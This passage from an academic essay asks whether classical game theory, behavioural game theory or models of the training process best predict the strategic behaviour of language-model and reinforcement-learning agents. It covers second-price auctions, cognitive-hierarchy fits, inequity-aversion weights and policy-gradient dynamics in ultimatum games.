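We might expect classical theory to predict best when one choice is optimal whatever the others do. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two models in an auction of this kind. In the simplest version, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at 10 should bid 10, because her bid decides only whether she wins, not what she pays. If she bids less, she may lose an item she could have won for less than 10, and if she bids more, she may have to pay more than 10.

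One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials. The second did so in only 3.3 per cent of them, although its bids were usually close. The item always went to the bidder that valued it most, so classical theory predicted the winner with both models but the exact bids of only the first. Counting exact matches probably makes the second model look worse than it was, since bidding 9.90 instead of 10 would seldom change the result.

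Affonso also reports that his models came close to truthful bidding in such auctions. They differed from each other much less in competition than in cooperation, so a classical forecast may be safer for an auction than for a game that rewards mutual trust.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, fitted a behavioural model that combines a cognitive hierarchy with logit errors to 22 language models in 13 games. A level-*k* player has precision *λₖ* = *γk*, so players who reason further make fewer errors. The researchers estimated the average level, *τ*, and also *γ*, which is meant to capture how much the setting of the game affects precision.

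They estimated both parameters separately for each game. This is reasonable for comparing language models within a game, but it doesn't show that the behavioural model can predict choices in a game it hasn't seen. In a game with two players and two actions each, the data reduce to two frequencies, and two free parameters can often fit both closely. A harder test would be to fit the parameters on some of the 13 games and predict choices in the rest.

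Jia and colleagues also found that giving a model a demographic identity could change its estimated reasoning. GPT-4o seemed to reason more strategically with female traits than with male ones. Because the payoffs were the same, classical theory gives no reason to expect a difference. The estimated parameters therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

Even parameters that describe a model well might not describe an agent built on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that studies of strategic behaviour have typically used plain models prompted with a script, without tools or added reasoning steps.

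### Does human-like punishment favour behavioural theory?

Even if multi-agent training leads agents to punish unfairness as people do, that alone does not show that behavioural game theory, which was built to describe people, will predict the agents better than classical game theory.

Classical game theory can explain strategic punishment, which can be part of an equilibrium between patient players, but not refusals that can't benefit the responder. It also predicts that strategic punishment should disappear when players care little about future rewards, and Zheng and colleagues' Q-learners did settle on low offers when they gave those rewards little weight. But accepting every low offer can be an equilibrium too, so the theory is better at predicting when strategic punishment can't last than how much of it there will be.

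The inference also assumes that human parameters carry over to agents. Fehr and Schmidt's weights imply that 70 per cent of responders refuse an offer of a fifth of the sum, but Gemma-7B accepted almost any positive offer. Nothing about multi-agent training makes it likely to reproduce the human mixture of selfish and envious people, and a population of identical copies may contain no mixture at all. When Teo pooled differently configured models, a measure of relative spread rose from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human figure of 0.200, so an analyst may have to add the variety deliberately.

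She could estimate new weights from the agents, but a good fit would prove little by itself. If an agent refuses every offer below a share *s* of the sum, where *s* is less than one half, setting *a* = *s*/(1 − 2*s*) reproduces that threshold exactly. Inequity aversion can therefore describe an agent that demands at least 10 per cent of the sum as well as one that demands at least 40 per cent.

The analyst can test the weight by using it to predict behaviour in another game. Suppose one player has 8 units and the agent has 2, and the agent can spend 1 unit to remove 3 from the other player. This narrows the gap from 6 to 4, so it is worthwhile if *a* is greater than 0.5. An agent that demanded 40 per cent of the sum has *a* = 2 and should spend the unit, while one that demanded 10 per cent has *a* = 0.125 and should not. If these predictions failed, the weight would only restate the threshold.

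Evidence against one theory doesn't necessarily support the other. Llama 3.3 70B's odd response to cooperation contradicts both equilibrium play and the usual human pattern. Language models that offer well over half of the sum are also hard to reconcile with either theory. Even a theory that predicts every deal within each of two populations can fail when their members meet, if the populations have learned different standards of fairness.

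Human-like punishment would be good evidence for behavioural theory only if the agents punished when they had nothing to gain and the theory predicted their behaviour in other games with the same parameters. An analyst could rely on existing data about people only if those parameters were also close to human ones.

### Predicting from the training process

A third approach is to model how the agents learn. The analyst predicts how they will behave after training from their initial behaviour, learning rule and rewards, rather than from what a rational player or a typical human would do.

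This approach can explain differences that theories based only on the final game miss. In the same games with the same payoffs, Piche and colleagues' models became greedy under independent learning but mostly learned to cooperate under Advantage Alignment. The researchers chose Advantage Alignment because they expected it to lead to cooperation, so the result was predicted and not just explained afterwards.

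Roth and Erev's learning rule also did well across several games, but its starting behaviour was taken from people, so it predicted only how play would change from there.

Details of the learning rule can reverse the outcome. In the equations for the four-unit game given earlier, play that starts with 50 per cent low offers and 30 per cent acceptance ends with fair offers. Suppose instead that both agents use a simple policy-gradient method. Each agent's probability is a logistic function of a single number, which it adjusts in small steps to raise its expected reward. With *x* again the probability of a low offer and *y* the probability of accepting one, the equations become

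*x*′ = *x*²(1 − *x*)²(3*y* − 2)

*y*′ = *xy*²(1 − *y*)².

The extra factors make an agent slow to change the probability of an action it rarely takes. Low offers therefore fade much more slowly, and the responder keeps receiving enough of them to learn to accept them. From the same starting point, low offers fall to about 6 per cent, and by then the acceptance rate has reached two-thirds. Low offers then become profitable again and come to dominate.

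A researcher could easily miss the reversal. If acceptance starts at 20 per cent instead of 30, low offers fall to about 0.2 per cent before they recover. A training run that ended around then would seem to have produced a lasting fair split. Classical theory and inequity aversion can't distinguish these cases, because neither includes the learning rule or the starting point.

This approach is informative because it is sensitive to details, but an analyst can use it only if they know the algorithm, the rewards, the training partners and how the agents behaved at the start. Someone negotiating with another company's agent may know none of these. Small technical faults can also matter, as in the two Advantage Alignment runs that ended in greed. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, self-play mostly moved prices in the seller's favour even though the rules treated buyers and sellers alike, which would have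 been hard to predict from the rewards alone.

Learning models also have parameters, such as the learning rate, the amount of exploration and how quickly agents forget. An analyst can tune these after seeing the results as easily as she can tune a weight on fairness, so learning models need the same test on new games. Equations that track two probabilities may be of little use for predicting a language model, because training it on one situation can change its response to another.

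Researchers could adapt the experiment proposed earlier to compare the theories directly on simple learners. They would give agents trained with different discount factors a single, final offer of 1 from a stranger. Classical theory predicts no refusals if the agents know that the game is played only once. Fehr and Schmidt's human weights predict that about 40 per cent of responders will refuse, whatever discount factor they were trained with. A model of the training process would predict refusals mainly after training with high discount factors, and only if the agents carried the habit of refusing over to single games. The researchers could record these predictions before training, score them against the results, and then score them again in a game with different payoffs.
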